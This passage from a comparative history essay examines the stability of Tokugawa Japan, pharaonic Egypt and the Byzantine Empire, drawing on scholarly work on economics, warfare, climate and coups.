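| 1804 | 30.7 | 49.6 | 12.7 | 828 |
| 1846 | 32.2 | 56.6 | 13.3 | 903 |

Between 1600 and 1846 farm output more than doubled. About two-thirds of the increase came from cultivating more land and a third from higher yields. Population almost doubled, but nearly all of that growth came before 1721. It then barely grew for more than a century, which included severe famines in the 1780s and 1830s. Income per head rose by about 35%, almost entirely after 1721, as villagers took up crafts and trade alongside farming. The estimates could be off by 10% in either direction, but even the highest figure for 1600 is below the lowest for 1846. Growth was slower than in Britain, the leading economy of the time, and Japanese income fell from 62% of the British level to 30% over the same years.

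Peace and the shoguns' controls produced some of this growth. The shogunate standardised coins and measures and improved the roads. The lords had moved the samurai from the villages into castle towns, where merchants sold them what they needed. The share of people living in towns of at least 10,000 rose from 6% in 1600 to 13% in 1721.

The government collected little of the gain in tax. Officials taxed each village on an estimate of its harvest, and they seem to have stopped updating the estimates after the mid-eighteenth century. Harvests were often about twice the official figure. Steele and colleagues report that spending exceeded revenue across Japan from the eighteenth century, and lords responded by borrowing, cutting their samurai's stipends or trying to raise taxes.

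Villagers resisted, though according to Moore open rebellion almost stopped between 1640 and 1720. It then revived, and violent protest increased sharply after about 1765. Counts depend on what historians include. Steele and colleagues use a list of 1,787 petitions, mass desertions and revolts in the lords' domains between 1603 and 1868, an average of about one every forty years in each of the 267 domains. *Cycles and Repertoires of Popular Contention in Early Modern Japan* (White 1993) counts 7,664 incidents between 1590 and 1877, including social conflicts that were not protests against the government.

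*Review of James W. White's Ikki* (2022) summarises his later book as arguing, contrary to the usual explanation, that protest grew out of rising affluence. Villagers who had something to protect calculated that protesting would stop their rulers from taking more. But Moore expects that well-off farmers took most of the gains while poor ones fell into debt and lost their land. This is close to Olson's argument that growth creates both winners and losers who no longer fit the old order. In Japan, this happened without any great invention.

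Protest sometimes won concessions. In 1690 about 1,400 villagers from Nobeoka in the south-west walked into a neighbouring domain after their lord refused to lower taxes. They negotiated for ten months through the neighbouring lord, won all their demands and went home. In 1816 farmers in Kakegawa, on the Pacific coast, obtained two tax cuts after a storm ruined their crops, but the lord then ordered the village leaders executed.

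Steele and colleagues tested whether such cases were typical. They found that in 1868 tax rates were roughly 5% lower in domains that had experienced insurrections than in similar domains that had not, while petitions alone made no difference. Their tax data cover only 1868, so they cannot show that rates fell after a revolt. Heavy taxes should, if anything, have provoked more revolts, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. But poor domains might have had both low taxes and angry farmers, which could explain the gap even if revolts did not lower taxes.

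Kim compared 68 provinces and found slower population growth and more unrest where the shogunate's officials and retainers ran a larger share of the villages. He argues that a hereditary lord had reason to look after land that his descendants would inherit, while an official might move on within a few years. The shogunate's land lay largely around the great cities, where disease killed many migrants from the countryside, so location may account for part of the difference in population growth.

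These protests stayed local, which was important for the regime. Steele and colleagues found only one revolt that crossed domain boundaries, in 1764. Villagers wanted concessions from their lord and had no allies among the samurai. Vlastos (1990), who studied the Fukushima area in the north-east, concluded that protest increased markedly at the end of the period but that peasants did not become a prime force in the shogunate's fall. They had nevertheless helped to keep the shogunate short of money.

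### The emperor's title

Japan also had an emperor throughout this period. The imperial family had reigned for more than a thousand years, although military rulers had held most of the power since the late twelfth century. Ieyasu took away the authority and wealth that the court in Kyoto still had, and a code of 1615 required emperors to devote themselves above all to learning. The emperor formally remained sovereign and appointed each shogun, but no shogun visited Kyoto between 1634 and 1863.

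Judged by titles alone, Japan had one of the most stable monarchies in the world, but the emperor's power had passed to regents, then to successive lines of shoguns, and for long stretches to nobody. The survival of a title is weak evidence that a political balance has lasted. Keeping the emperor helped each new ruler, who could present himself as the emperor's deputy instead of founding a new state. It also left a second source of legitimacy for anyone who wanted to remove the shogun.

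### From Perry to the coup

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy entered the bay below Edo with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open relations. The shogunate had turned away a Russian envoy in 1805 and an American squadron in 1846. By 1853 its officials knew that British steamships had helped to defeat China in the Opium War, and they doubted they could win a war. In 1854 they opened two ports to American ships in need of supplies.

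The treaties of 1858 with five Western powers went much further. They opened more ports to trade, fixed low import duties that Japan could not raise on its own, and let foreigners accused of crimes be tried by their own consuls instead of Japanese courts. The Japanese came to call them the unequal treaties.

Before answering Perry, the shogunate's chief councillor asked all the lords for their opinion, including those the regime had always kept out of national affairs. He also lifted the ban on large ships, since the country needed a navy. In 1858 the shogunate asked the emperor to approve the trade treaty with the United States. He refused, but the shogunate's leading minister, Ii Naosuke, had it signed anyway. Samurai who thought this a betrayal killed Ii in 1860. In 1862 the shogunate cut the lords' attendance at Edo to a hundred days every three years, partly so that they could spend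 more on coastal defence. It also let their families go home, ending a hostage system that had lasted more than two centuries. When it tried to restore the old rule two years later, many lords ignored it.

Two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, learned about Western weapons when foreign ships attacked them. In 1862 samurai in a Satsuma lord's procession killed an English merchant, Charles Richardson, whom they met on the highway, and a British squadron bombarded Satsuma's capital the next year. Chōshū, at the western end of the main island, fired on foreign ships in 1863 and lost its coastal guns to a fleet from four nations in 1864. Leaders in both domains concluded that they could not expel the foreigners and started buying weapons from them. The shogunate had cut Chōshū off from foreign arms, so in 1865 Chōshū bought about 7,000 guns at Nagasaki in Satsuma's name. The two domains, long rivals,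 made a secret pact early in 1866.

That summer the shogunate sent a much larger army against Chōshū. Satsuma refused to take part, and some of the lords who joined brought matchlocks and armour against riflemen trained to fight in small, dispersed units. The campaign failed, and the young shogun died during it. His successor, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, formally returned his authority to the emperor in November 1867, probably expecting to lead whatever council replaced him. On 3 January 1868 troops from Satsuma and its allies seized the palace gates and proclaimed the restoration of imperial rule.

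Later that month, Yoshinobu's army of about 15,000 marched on Kyoto and lost to a force of about 5,000. Once the other side raised the emperor's banner, some lords on the shogunate's side defected. The domain of Yodo, whose lord was one of the shogunate's senior councillors, shut its castle gates against the retreating troops. Edo surrendered in the spring, and the last fighting ended in 1869.

### New weapons and old strains

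The shogunate had lived with debt and rising protest for about a century before Perry came, without any lord trying to overthrow it. This suggests that debt and protest alone would not have ended it when it fell. Western steam warships first made it too dangerous to refuse foreign demands. Then, in the 1860s, Western rifles let a domain with money double its firepower in a few months. Under the old rules that would have taken years, and the shogunate would have heard of it from the gunsmiths.

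Powell's model predicts conflict from a jump of this kind, and both sides behaved roughly as it suggests. The shogunate attacked Chōshū while the domain was rearming. By 1867 Yoshinobu had French officers training his own troops, and the leaders of Satsuma and Chōshū feared that he would soon be too strong to remove. Fear only partly explains their actions, because they also had ambitions and grievances. Japan's isolation had made the jump larger, because two centuries of foreign improvements to guns arrived within fifteen years.

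Weapons alone do not explain the shogunate's defeat in 1868, because it also bought rifles and had the larger army. By then, foreign pressure had led it to give up most of the controls that had made it hard for lords to form a coalition, and to sign treaties the emperor had rejected. These steps did severe damage because Ieyasu's compromise had left the lords with their own armies and the emperor with his title.

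Western navies also threatened China and Korea, but the dynasties there survived the threat much longer than the Tokugawa shogunate did. The Qing lost the Opium War in 1842 and lasted until 1912, despite enormous rebellions, and the Korean royal house kept its throne until 1910. Unlike Japan, neither country had some 260 hereditary lords with their own armies, or a second monarch in whose name those lords could fight.

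## Was pharaonic Egypt one stable state?

Egypt had pharaohs for more than ten times as long as Japan had Tokugawa shoguns, and for most of that time its people farmed, wrote and built temples in much the same way. If slow technical change keeps states together, Egypt should be one of the best examples. But it is a good example only if the pharaohs ruled one lasting state rather than several states that used the same titles.

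A king first united the Nile valley and the delta around 3100 BC. Manetho, an Egyptian priest who wrote in Greek in the third century BC, sorted the kings into thirty dynasties. Some dynasties ruled different parts of the country at the same time, and the Seventh may never have existed. Modern historians have grouped the dynasties into three long periods of unity, the Old, Middle and New Kingdoms, with an "intermediate period" after each. Feinman and Moreno García's *Power and Regions in Ancient States* treats division as a basic part of Egypt's history rather than the interruption that the name "intermediate period" suggests. It treats the local rulers who claimed to be king and fought each other for supremacy the same way.

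The dates in the table are approximate, and the earliest could be wrong by a century or more.

| Period | Years BC | Length | Who ruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early dynasties and Old Kingdom | 3100–2180 | 920 | One king |
| First Intermediate Period | 2180–2050 | 130 | Rival kings, later based at Heracleopolis in the north and Thebes in the south |
| Middle Kingdom | 2050–1800 | 250 | One king |
| Decline and Second Intermediate Period | 1800–1550 | 250 | Weakening kings until about 1650, then foreign kings in the north and Theban kings in the south |
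| New Kingdom | 1550–1070 | 480 | One king |
| Third Intermediate Period | 1070–664 | 406 | Mostly rival rulers, then Nubian kings and Assyrian invaders |
| Late Period under Egyptian kings | 664–525 and 404–343 | 200 | One king |
| Persian rule | 525–404 and 343–332 | 132 | The king of Persia |

Rival kings or foreign rulers held Egypt for about 920 of these 2,770 years, or a third of the time. The share falls to 28% if the kings of 1800–1650, who slowly lost control of the country, count as rulers of a united Egypt. It rises to 35–40% if the count continues to the Roman conquest of 30 BC and treats the Ptolemies, the Macedonian family who ruled from 305 BC, as foreigners. These figures are all slightly too high, because a few kings of the Third Intermediate Period controlled most of the country.

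Egypt therefore did not remain one state for three thousand years. But its first united period lasted about nine centuries, more than three times as long as Tokugawa rule.

Kings were not always safe even when Egypt was united. Amenemhat I, who took the throne around 1985 BC and was probably not of royal blood, fought an enemy inside Egypt and died in a palace conspiracy. His son and later kings of the dynasty made their heirs co-rulers, apparently to prevent disputes over the succession.

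### Fourteen centuries with the same bow

Egyptian farming relied on the Nile flood. Monsoon rain in the Ethiopian highlands raised the river from June, and the water peaked in August and September. Farmers built dikes across the valley to trap the water in basins, where it soaked the ground for about two months. They then drained it back into the river and sowed barley and wheat in the wet soil. *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions* (Mayshar, Moav and Neeman 2017) notes that this system lasted with only minor variations for about five thousand years, until engineers built the first Aswan dam in the early twentieth century. The flood also left fresh silt every year, so farmers did not have to find new ways of keeping the soil fertile.

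Machines for lifting water came late to Egypt. The shaduf, a bucket on a counterweighted pole, appears in Egyptian tomb paintings of the New Kingdom, long after Mesopotamians had begun to use it. It let people water gardens and small plots when the river was low. The *saqiya*, a water-lifting wheel, was in use by the mid-third century BC, but most grain still depended on the flood.

Egyptians built their largest pyramids early, at Giza in the twenty-sixth century BC. Middle Kingdom kings built much smaller ones, while some provincial nobles of the time had tombs of almost royal size. Since craftsmen could still produce such work, the kings had probably lost revenue and labour, not technical knowledge.

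Weapons changed just as slowly at first. According to Colleen Darnell's *Archery in Ancient Egypt*, the army used only simple bows, each made from a single piece of wood, until about 1700 BC, fourteen centuries after unification. Arrowheads were mostly flint until bronze ones came into use in the second millennium BC, and iron stayed rare and precious, according to WorldHistory.us' *The development and design of bows and arrows used for warfare*.

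Egypt broke up for the first time during these fourteen centuries. The Old Kingdom ended about five hundred years before the new bow arrived, and no foreign army had conquered it. This is the clearest case so far of a state with static technology breaking up from within. The Middle Kingdom then reunited the country with the same weapons and farming, and it too had begun to break up before 1700.

### The Hyksos and the chariot

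The new weapons arrived in the second period of division. People from the Levant, the eastern coast of the Mediterranean, had lived for generations at Avaris in the eastern delta as traders, sailors and soldiers. Around 1650 BC a line of kings from this community took control of northern Egypt. Egyptians called these kings "rulers of foreign lands", and historians use the Greek form of the phrase, Hyksos.

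Egyptians had no horses or chariots before the Hyksos, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Weapons in Ancient Egypt*. The composite bow, made of wood, horn and sinew glued together, came into use at about the same time and shot arrows with much more force than a simple bow. The Middle Kingdom's central government began to lose control soon after 1800, about a century before the composite bow appeared, so these weapons don't explain its fall. According to World History Encyclopedia, the Hyksos gained their foothold because the government was already weak. Their weapons may have helped them keep the north.

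The Theban kings, who held only a small territory in the south, copied them. According to an article on the site Weapons and Warfare, the Thebans had to train large numbers of young men to use horses and chariots. The article also cites the Egyptologist Ian Shaw's view that no single cause explains the military changes of this period. Around 1550 the Thebans captured Avaris and founded the New Kingdom, which used chariot archers to conquer an empire in Nubia and the Levant.

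Like guns in Japan, the new weapons reached a country that was already divided and was reunified within a few generations. Egypt is therefore a second case against the idea that a major military invention generally breaks up a state.

Egypt was also divided before it lost to armies with iron weapons. Rival rulers had split the country for most of the previous four centuries when the Assyrians invaded in the 670s BC and sacked Thebes in 663. Assyria was a far larger empire as well, so its victory is weak evidence of how a united Egypt would have coped with iron.

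### Mesopotamia under similar conditions

Mesopotamia, the land around the Tigris and Euphrates in what is now Iraq, is the best available comparison with Egypt. Its people also lived on irrigated barley, kept written accounts and fought with copper and then bronze weapons.

Southern Mesopotamia was split among more than thirty city-states in the late fourth and third millennia BC. Sargon of Akkad first united them in about 2350, and his state lasted less than two centuries. The kings of Ur built another state in about 2100, and it lasted one century. Hammurabi of Babylon built a third between 1790 and 1760. It weakened under his heirs and collapsed by about 1600.

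Egypt was united under one king at a time for at least three-quarters of the period from 3000 to 1600 BC. Southern Mesopotamia was united for at most about a third of that period, even if we count every year of its three territorial states. Technology changed slowly in both societies, so slow technical change cannot explain a difference that large.

The match is imperfect because Mesopotamians were somewhat more inventive, with earlier wheeled vehicles and more complicated canals. Comparisons that stop at 1600 BC also overstate the contrast, because the Kassites, a people from outside the region, later ruled a united Babylonia for about three centuries. Political division did not always bring violence, either. In the four centuries after the fall of Ur, heavy fighting between the Babylonian kingdoms was concentrated in about 180 years.

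### Deserts, harvests and the crown

The simplest explanation for Egypt's unity is its geography. Deserts lie on both sides of the valley, and rapids in the south hindered ships from Nubia. Nearly everyone lived close to the river, where boats drifted north with the current and sailed south with the prevailing wind, so a king could move soldiers and grain to almost any town. These conditions probably explain why no foreign power ruled any large part of Egypt during its first fourteen centuries. The barriers mattered less once Egypt's neighbours had horses and large empires. After 1070 BC Libyan, Nubian, Assyrian, Persian and Macedonian rulers held the country or much of it.

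Geography could also have trapped the farmers. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued in 1970 that the first states arose where people could not escape a conqueror by moving away, and the economic historian Robert Allen applied the idea to Egypt in 1997. A farmer who left the valley would have had to live in the desert, so officials could take a large part of his harvest without driving him away. Mayshar and colleagues accept that this fits Egypt but object that it does not explain why northern and southern Mesopotamia had such different institutions. Carneiro's theory is also about how states begin rather than how they last. Deserts and marshes also surrounded the farmers of southern Mesopotamia, who ended up under many small states.

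Mayshar and colleagues propose that the difference came from what officials could learn about the harvest. In their model, a farmer gets a good crop only if the season is good and he works hard. The ruler cannot see how hard the farmer works and has only an imperfect sign of the season, such as the height of the flood. The ruler can rely on a bonus for a good crop, or can also threaten to evict the farmer after a bad crop in what looked like a good year. Eviction is expensive, and a ruler with an unreliable sign would often evict farmers who had worked hard.

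In their numerical example, a good crop is worth 1.1 and a bad one 0.6, and four seasons in five are good, so the average crop is worth 1. A family needs 0.6 to live and work for a year, and replacing a farmer costs as much as two average crops. If the sign is unreliable, the ruler does best never to evict anyone, and on average he collects 0.30 and the farmer keeps 0.70. Their formulas imply that evicting farmers raises the ruler's income only if the sign is right more than about 84% of the time. With a perfect sign he collects 0.37, nearly a quarter more. The same reasoning applies to a king and his governors. If the king can tell roughly what a district should yield, a governor who hides part of the tax risks his job and cannot build up the wealth to challenge the king.

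From the third millennium BC, Egyptian officials recorded the height of the annual flood, and they could use it to estimate the harvest months ahead because each flood affected all the fields in a basin in much the same way. They could not easily predict the next year's harvest, since floods varied greatly and a very high one could be as damaging as a very low one. In southern Mesopotamia the rivers were low when the crops needed water and high when farmers were about to harvest. Growing anything there required canals, and only local managers knew who had received how much water. A king who conquered a city still needed its leading families to collect his taxes, and they kept enough power to break away.

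The evidence for the Egyptian half of this argument is limited. The clearest account of officials setting taxes by the Nile flood comes from the Middle Ages, and Mayshar and colleagues conjecture that the pharaohs did the same. The model assumes a ruler with no armed rivals, so it cannot describe a civil war.

The flood was also as easy to measure in 2100 BC, when Egypt was divided, as in 2500 BC, when it was united. If this let kings dismiss governors, they should have been able to do so throughout, but Mayshar and colleagues find posts that the king could freely revoke mainly in the early Old Kingdom. Later, leading families controlled the same provinces for generations, at least eight in the best-documented cases. At Elkab in the south, the heir to the governorship gave up the post to a relative to settle a debt. Easy taxation probably helped the first kings build a strong state, but it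 did not stop their successors from losing control of the provinces.

Royal ideology may explain why Egypt kept reuniting. *Defining social complexity in early Egypt* (Baines 1999) discusses a carved stone palette from about 3000 BC, one of a group of objects that celebrated the king for creating and sustaining order. In a passage that the blogger Heller quotes, Baines and Norman Yoffee argue that Egyptians could not imagine their country without a king, because he was the only formal link between people and gods. They add that regional leaders who did not call themselves king emerged in significant numbers only around 750 BC.

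This belief did not prevent civil war. If full authority could belong only to the king of all Egypt, an ambitious governor had a reason to claim the whole country, and his rivals had a reason to fight him for it. Mesopotamian cities, by contrast, had their own gods, assemblies and traditions, and many of their leaders wanted independence more than a larger kingdom. Ideology therefore fits Egypt's pattern of division and reunification better than it fits continuous stability. This explanation is hard to test, however, because the kings who won the wars commissioned most of the monuments that serve as evidence.

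None of these explanations requires technological stagnation, although slow change may have helped in each case. If a neighbour had acquired horses and large armies in 2500 BC, the desert would have stopped protecting Egypt much sooner.

### Low floods and the end of the Old Kingdom

Geography and ideology changed little over the centuries, so they cannot explain why Egypt broke up when it did, but the Nile flood did change. In the 1970s Barbara Bell argued that a long run of low floods had brought down the Old Kingdom. Manning (2025), in *The Nile and Climate History, 3000 BCE to 30 BCE*, reviews her textual evidence. Ankhtifi, a governor in the south, described extreme famine on the walls of his tomb. Other governors recorded that they had fed their districts in years when the river was low enough to expose sandbanks. These men had a motive to exaggerate, because a worse famine made their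 generosity more impressive. Bell also used the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, a poem about social chaos, but it survives only in a much later copy and scholars disagree about whether it describes real events.

Physical evidence also points to a drier period. Stanley, Krom and colleagues, in *Nile flow failure at the end of the Old Kingdom, Egypt*, argue from strontium isotopes and minerals that the river failed then. *Holocene Nile dynamics shaped the physical and cultural landscape of ancient Nubia* (2026) reports that upstream, in Sudan, the Nile stopped cutting into its bed and began to fill its valley with up to 12 metres of sediment. That change dates to roughly 2000 BC, about two centuries after the crisis, so the link between them is loose.

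Recent radiocarbon dating makes it much more plausible that Egypt's break-up in the First Intermediate Period coincided with a severe drought, which scientists date to about 2250 BC. An older chronology placed the start of the period around 2118 BC, more than a century after the drought. *Resolution of the High versus Low debate for Old and Middle Kingdom* (Erdil, Webster and colleagues, 2025) combined 160 radiocarbon measurements, 48 of them new, with records of how long each king reigned. It dated the start to between 2283 and 2158 BC, depending on the reign lengths assumed. This 125-year range is too wide to show whether the drought or the break-up came first.

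Scholars dispute the order of events. *Dynamics of Catastrophic Collapse and Recovery of Egyptian Civilization 2200-2000 BC* (2003) presents a strong version of the climate argument, in which a series of exceptionally low floods was instrumental in a sudden collapse. About forty years of famine and disorder followed before capable provincial administrators restored order. The geographer Karl Butzer came to think that the state had been weakening for much longer. In Manning's summary of his view, economic decline began about 160 years before the collapse, as kings granted tax exemptions and lost revenue from trade, and failed floods may then have triggered the final crisis.

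Other researchers doubt that Egypt collapsed. Lawler (2015), in *Did Egypt's Old Kingdom Die—or Simply Fade Away?*, reports that new research is changing the view that the country fell into a long era of chaos. Excavations show that several southern towns, including Edfu and Dendera, grew after the monarchy broke up. Their residents built granaries larger than one family needed and used seals in everyday business.

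If drought ended the Old Kingdom, the north should have suffered most, because when the Nile flood failed in 1877, 40% of Egypt's irrigated land went without water, most of it in the delta and the northern valley. Some archaeologists find abandoned settlements in the delta, but others describe the kingdom of Heracleopolis, which covered much of the north, as thriving. Drought probably made an existing crisis worse, but the evidence is too coarse to show that it caused the crisis.

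Neither drought nor tax exemptions involved new technology. A society that stops inventing still faces bad harvests and officials who keep revenue for themselves, and its farmers are no better protected against a failed flood than their ancestors were.

### Eruptions and revolts under the Ptolemies

The evidence on floods and unrest is much better for Egypt under the Ptolemies, roughly two thousand years after the Old Kingdom fell. Large volcanic eruptions throw sulphur into the upper atmosphere, which weakens the monsoon and lowers the Nile. They also leave sulphate in polar ice, which scientists can date to within a year or two for the past 2,500 years. Eruptions are a useful test of whether low floods led to unrest because no revolt or tax policy could have caused them.

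In *Volcanic suppression of Nile summer flooding triggers revolt and constrains interstate conflict* (2017), Manning, Ludlow and colleagues used flood heights that officials measured near Cairo between AD 622 and 1902, and found that the Nile flood was on average 22 centimetres lower in years with large eruptions. They then compared the dates of 16 eruptions between 297 and 38 BC with the start dates of ten revolts against the Ptolemies. Three revolts began in an eruption year and five more in the two years after one. By chance, fewer than one of the ten should have begun in an eruption year, and about two in an eruption year or the two years after it. When they assigned the eruptions random dates a million times, more than 98% of the trials produced fewer matches than the real dates.

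Ten revolts are a small sample, and the date of one is uncertain, although the result holds without it. Manning and colleagues also found that wars between the Ptolemies and their main rival, the Seleucid Empire, tended to end soon after eruptions, but they found no link between eruptions and the start of wars. In 245 BC Ptolemy III broke off a successful campaign that had reached Babylon because of unrest at home. In a decree of 238 BC, priests praised him for importing grain at great expense after the Nile flood failed.

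They warn against treating climate as the single cause. Many Egyptians resented heavy taxes and a Greek-speaking elite, and several eruptions passed without a revolt. The Ptolemies survived even a revolt that kept much of the south out of their control for twenty years from 207 BC. Failed floods clearly threatened civil peace under their rule, but the evidence that the floods threatened the state's survival is weaker, since Rome, not a revolt, ended the dynasty in 30 BC.

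The Ptolemaic findings make it more plausible that low floods contributed to earlier crises, but they cannot prove this or date those crises. The precise ice-core dates do not reach back to the Old Kingdom, and its people, unlike Ptolemaic Egyptians, did not live under a recently arrived foreign elite.

### Old titles, new balances of power

Much of Egypt's reputation for stability comes from things that were easy to preserve, such as royal titles, the style of temple reliefs and the art that Plato admired. Kings had good reasons to preserve them. Mentuhotep II, who reunited Egypt around 2050 BC, had to win over powerful provincial nobles, and he decorated many local temples in the south, where he most needed support. The kings after him claimed to have restored the ancient order, but they shared power with families who had grown rich from trade and never collected revenue on the scale of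 the Old Kingdom.

Court writers of the Middle Kingdom described the chaos that followed when Egypt had no proper king, which made the new dynasty look like a return to normal. Later kings edited the record more directly. In the thirteenth century BC Seti I had a list of his predecessors carved in his temple at Abydos. It presents an unbroken line of kings, but it skips from the Twelfth Dynasty to the founder of the Eighteenth, leaving out the Hyksos and everyone else who reigned in the two and a half centuries between them.

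Foreign rulers used the same forms because these made conquest look like lawful succession. The Hyksos and the Persians took pharaonic titles. The Ptolemies built the temple at Edfu in a style more than a thousand years old, and under Roman rule Egyptian priests still carved emperors as pharaohs making offerings to the gods. The last dated hieroglyphic inscription is from AD 394, more than four centuries after Egypt stopped being a sovereign state.

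## How did Byzantium last a thousand years with such insecure emperors?

The Byzantine Empire has a better claim than pharaonic Egypt to be one lasting state, but its rulers were much less secure than the state. In 330 the emperor Constantine made Constantinople, now Istanbul, a capital of the Roman Empire. After 395 separate emperors governed the two halves, and the eastern emperor ruled Greece, Asia Minor (most of modern Turkey), Syria and Egypt from Constantinople. His subjects and their descendants called themselves Romans. Anthony Kaldellis, a historian at the University of Chicago, pointed out in an interview with Thought Economics that early modern western scholars gave the state the name "Byzantium" after it had fallen.

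Crusaders from western Europe took Constantinople in 1204. Byzantine rulers held out in exile, and those based at Nicaea in Asia Minor recovered the city in 1261. The Ottoman Turks captured it for good in 1453, 1,058 years after the division of the Roman Empire in 395. A strict count would stop at 1204 and give 809 years, still about three times the length of Tokugawa rule.

### How emperors lost the throne

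Dumbarton Oaks' *Rulers of Byzantium* covers 88 emperors and empresses between the division of the Roman Empire and 1453. Of these, 47 died naturally, one retired and two died in battle against foreigners. Rivals, rebels or plotters at home removed the other 38, or 43%. They killed 18, mutilated seven, sent eleven into exile or a monastery, and let two carry on in politics. Byzantine Chronicle's *Numbers & Statistics about the Emperors*, which includes a few more rulers, also finds that about half died of natural causes, and that victors blinded five emperors completely and a sixth in one eye.

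The most careful classification of how reigns ended is in Kuzenkov's *Political Violence in Byzantine Empire* (2024). He lists 208 reigns of officially recognised emperors, including co-emperors, from the first century to 1460, and sorts them by whether they ended through natural causes, internal politics or war with foreigners. Natural causes cover death from illness or age and voluntary abdication. Internal politics covers mutiny, conspiracy, palace coup and civil war, whether or not the emperor survived.

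| Count | Natural causes or retirement | Internal politics | Foreign war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbarton Oaks, division to 1453 | 55% | 43% | 2% |
| Kuzenkov, years 1–312 | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| Kuzenkov, 313–1460 | 40% | 54% | 5% |
| Kuzenkov, 988–1460 | 50% | 41% | 9% |

Kuzenkov's figure for the whole Christian period is higher than Dumbarton Oaks's, probably because he starts before the division of the empire and includes co-emperors. He did not publish the underlying list, so nobody can check individual cases. On these figures, between two-fifths and just over half of the emperors lost power to their own subjects. By comparison, all but the last of the fifteen Tokugawa shoguns died in office or handed over to an heir.

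Byzantine politics became less deadly for emperors than Roman politics had been. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2020) counts murder, suicide and death in battle as violent deaths, and finds that 43 of the 69 emperors up to 395 died violently. Its totals imply 33 of the 106 after that date. Kuzenkov finds that killing accounted for 92% of forcible removals of emperors before 313 and 42% afterwards, and he credits Christian morality for the change. Usurpers may also have learned from experience which alternatives to killing worked. Justinian II's enemies cut off his nose in 695, but he returned ten years later and took a bloody revenge. Blinding worked better, though Isaac II returned to the throne blind. No emperor came back from a monastery, and from 988 forced monastic vows were the most common way to remove one.

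Revolts were far more frequent than successful coups. Quirijnen (2025) reports in *Raising the Standard of Revolt* that the French historian Jean-Claude Cheynet found evidence of 223 revolts between 963 and 1210, nearly one a year, and adds that many local ones probably left no record. Some were civil wars that lasted years. Quirijnen connects the revolts with the growth of great estates during a long economic expansion, which resembles Olson's argument that growth unsettles the old order. Other historians doubt the connection, because a noble's power came mainly from closeness to the emperor.

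Emperors sometimes responded as the shoguns later did. After a major revolt, Basil II, who reigned from 976 to 1025, visited the estate of Eustathios Maleinos, a rebel ally rich enough to feed the imperial army at his own expense. Basil took him to Constantinople and never let him leave, and the treasury seized his property when he died. This was a single case, though, not a system covering every lord like the shoguns'.

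Byzantium therefore did very well on polity survival, badly on ruler security and not much better on civil peace. The coups happened partly because it had no settled rule of succession. According to Dumbarton Oaks' *Interlopers and Usurpers*, an emperor was fit to rule as long as he could keep power, and one family rarely kept the throne for more than a century.

### What changed and what did not

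Farming changed little. Peasants in 1200 used much the same light plough as peasants in 400, which suited the thin soils of the Mediterranean. The army changed more, mainly by copying its enemies. According to Armchair General, it learned the value of mounted archers from the Huns, steppe nomads who reached the Danube in the late fourth century. The Byzantines trained their own, gave them more armour and taught them to fight as lancers too, and these men played an important part in the sixth-century reconquest of North Africa and Italy. An army manual from around 600 prescribed stirrups for cavalrymen, which the Avars, another steppe people, had probably brought west.

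Siege warfare changed as well. In the late sixth century, the Avars and their Slav allies attacked Byzantine cities with a new stone-thrower, a long beam on a pivot that a crew swung by pulling on ropes. Byzantine armies soon had it too. In the twelfth century a heavier version appeared, powered by a falling weight instead of a crew, that threw much larger stones.

The most famous Byzantine invention, Greek fire, dates from the 670s, when a refugee from Syria named Kallinikos is said to have brought it to Constantinople. Sailors pumped a burning liquid, probably based on petroleum, through a tube at enemy ships, and it burned on water. It helped to defeat Arab fleets that attacked the city. Emperors guarded the recipe so closely that it was eventually lost, and nobody today knows exactly what was in it. No account of the crusaders' attack in 1203–04 clearly describes its use.

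The empire lost other abilities, at least for a time. Besiegers cut Constantinople's main aqueduct in 626, and historians think the city did without it until about 766, when the emperor had to bring in several thousand workmen from the provinces to repair it. No later Byzantine builder matched the width of the dome that Justinian's architects built for Hagia Sophia in the 530s. As with Egypt's shrinking pyramids, the cause was probably money and labour more than lost knowledge.

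Byzantium was thus close to static in farming but clearly not in war. It was less static than early Egypt, and its weapons changed more than Tokugawa guns did before the 1850s. The stirrup and the stone-thrower did not bring down the government. The army could adopt such innovations within a few decades, so an enemy's new weapon was usually a temporary disadvantage.

### Surviving the Arab conquests

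The empire suffered its worst losses to an enemy with no important technical advantage. In the 630s Arab armies, newly united under Islam, attacked the Byzantine and Persian empires, which had just exhausted each other in a quarter-century of war. By 642 they had taken Syria and Egypt, the richest Byzantine provinces. By 700 the empire had lost three-quarters of its territory, according to Open Letters Monthly's *Book Review*. The conquests are a large-scale example of Powell's point that a chief who unites quarrelling tribes can shift the balance of power without a new weapon.

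Persia's Sasanian dynasty fell to the Arabs in 651, after ruling for 425 years. Arab armies also raided Byzantine Asia Minor every year and tried four times between 653 and 782 to take Constantinople. In *The Empire That Would Not Die* (2016), John Haldon, a historian at Princeton, asked how a state that had lost so much could hold out against a larger and richer neighbour.

His answer is largely reorganisation. The field armies that had lost the east withdrew to Asia Minor, and each settled in a region that later took the army's name. These regions, the themes, gradually replaced the old Roman provinces. The general heading each theme came to hold civil as well as military authority. The government had lost much of its money income, so it relied more on supplies in kind to feed its soldiers.

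Farming adapted to the same needs. For well over a thousand years people in Asia Minor had grown grain, olives and walnuts and kept some animals. Pollen from lake mud shows this pattern breaking up in the seventh century. Production fell in the areas that armies fought over, and grain and livestock made up a larger share of what remained. In *The Empire That Would Not Die*, Haldon argues that northern districts, which Arab raids rarely reached, fed the armies and replaced Egypt as the capital's source of grain. De Rosen (2017), in a review of the book, finds this plausible but wonders whether the districts had enough to spare. The capital needed much less grain than before, since plague and the broken aqueduct had helped to shrink its population.

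Historians disagree about how much the themes contributed. Warren Treadgold thinks they did much to slow the Arab advance. Haldon calls it absurd to imagine farmer-soldiers in this period, yet he cites laws from the mid-eighth century as evidence that the army was becoming something like a militia. De Rosen calls these two claims contradictory and complains that Haldon never discusses what the themes did to save Asia Minor.

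The new system protected the state but made emperors less secure, because generals with their own troops and provinces were well placed to seize the throne. Seven emperors in a row lost power between 695 and 717. The last coup brought in Leo III, the general of a large theme in central Asia Minor. Within months an Arab army and fleet arrived, and Leo held Constantinople through a year-long siege. As an experienced soldier, he may well have done this better than the man he overthrew would have. But the coups also lost the empire territory. In 698 a fleet that had failed to keep Carthage, the capital of Byzantine Africa, rebelled on the way home and put one of its officers on the throne, and no emperor ever recovered the province.

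### The half that fell

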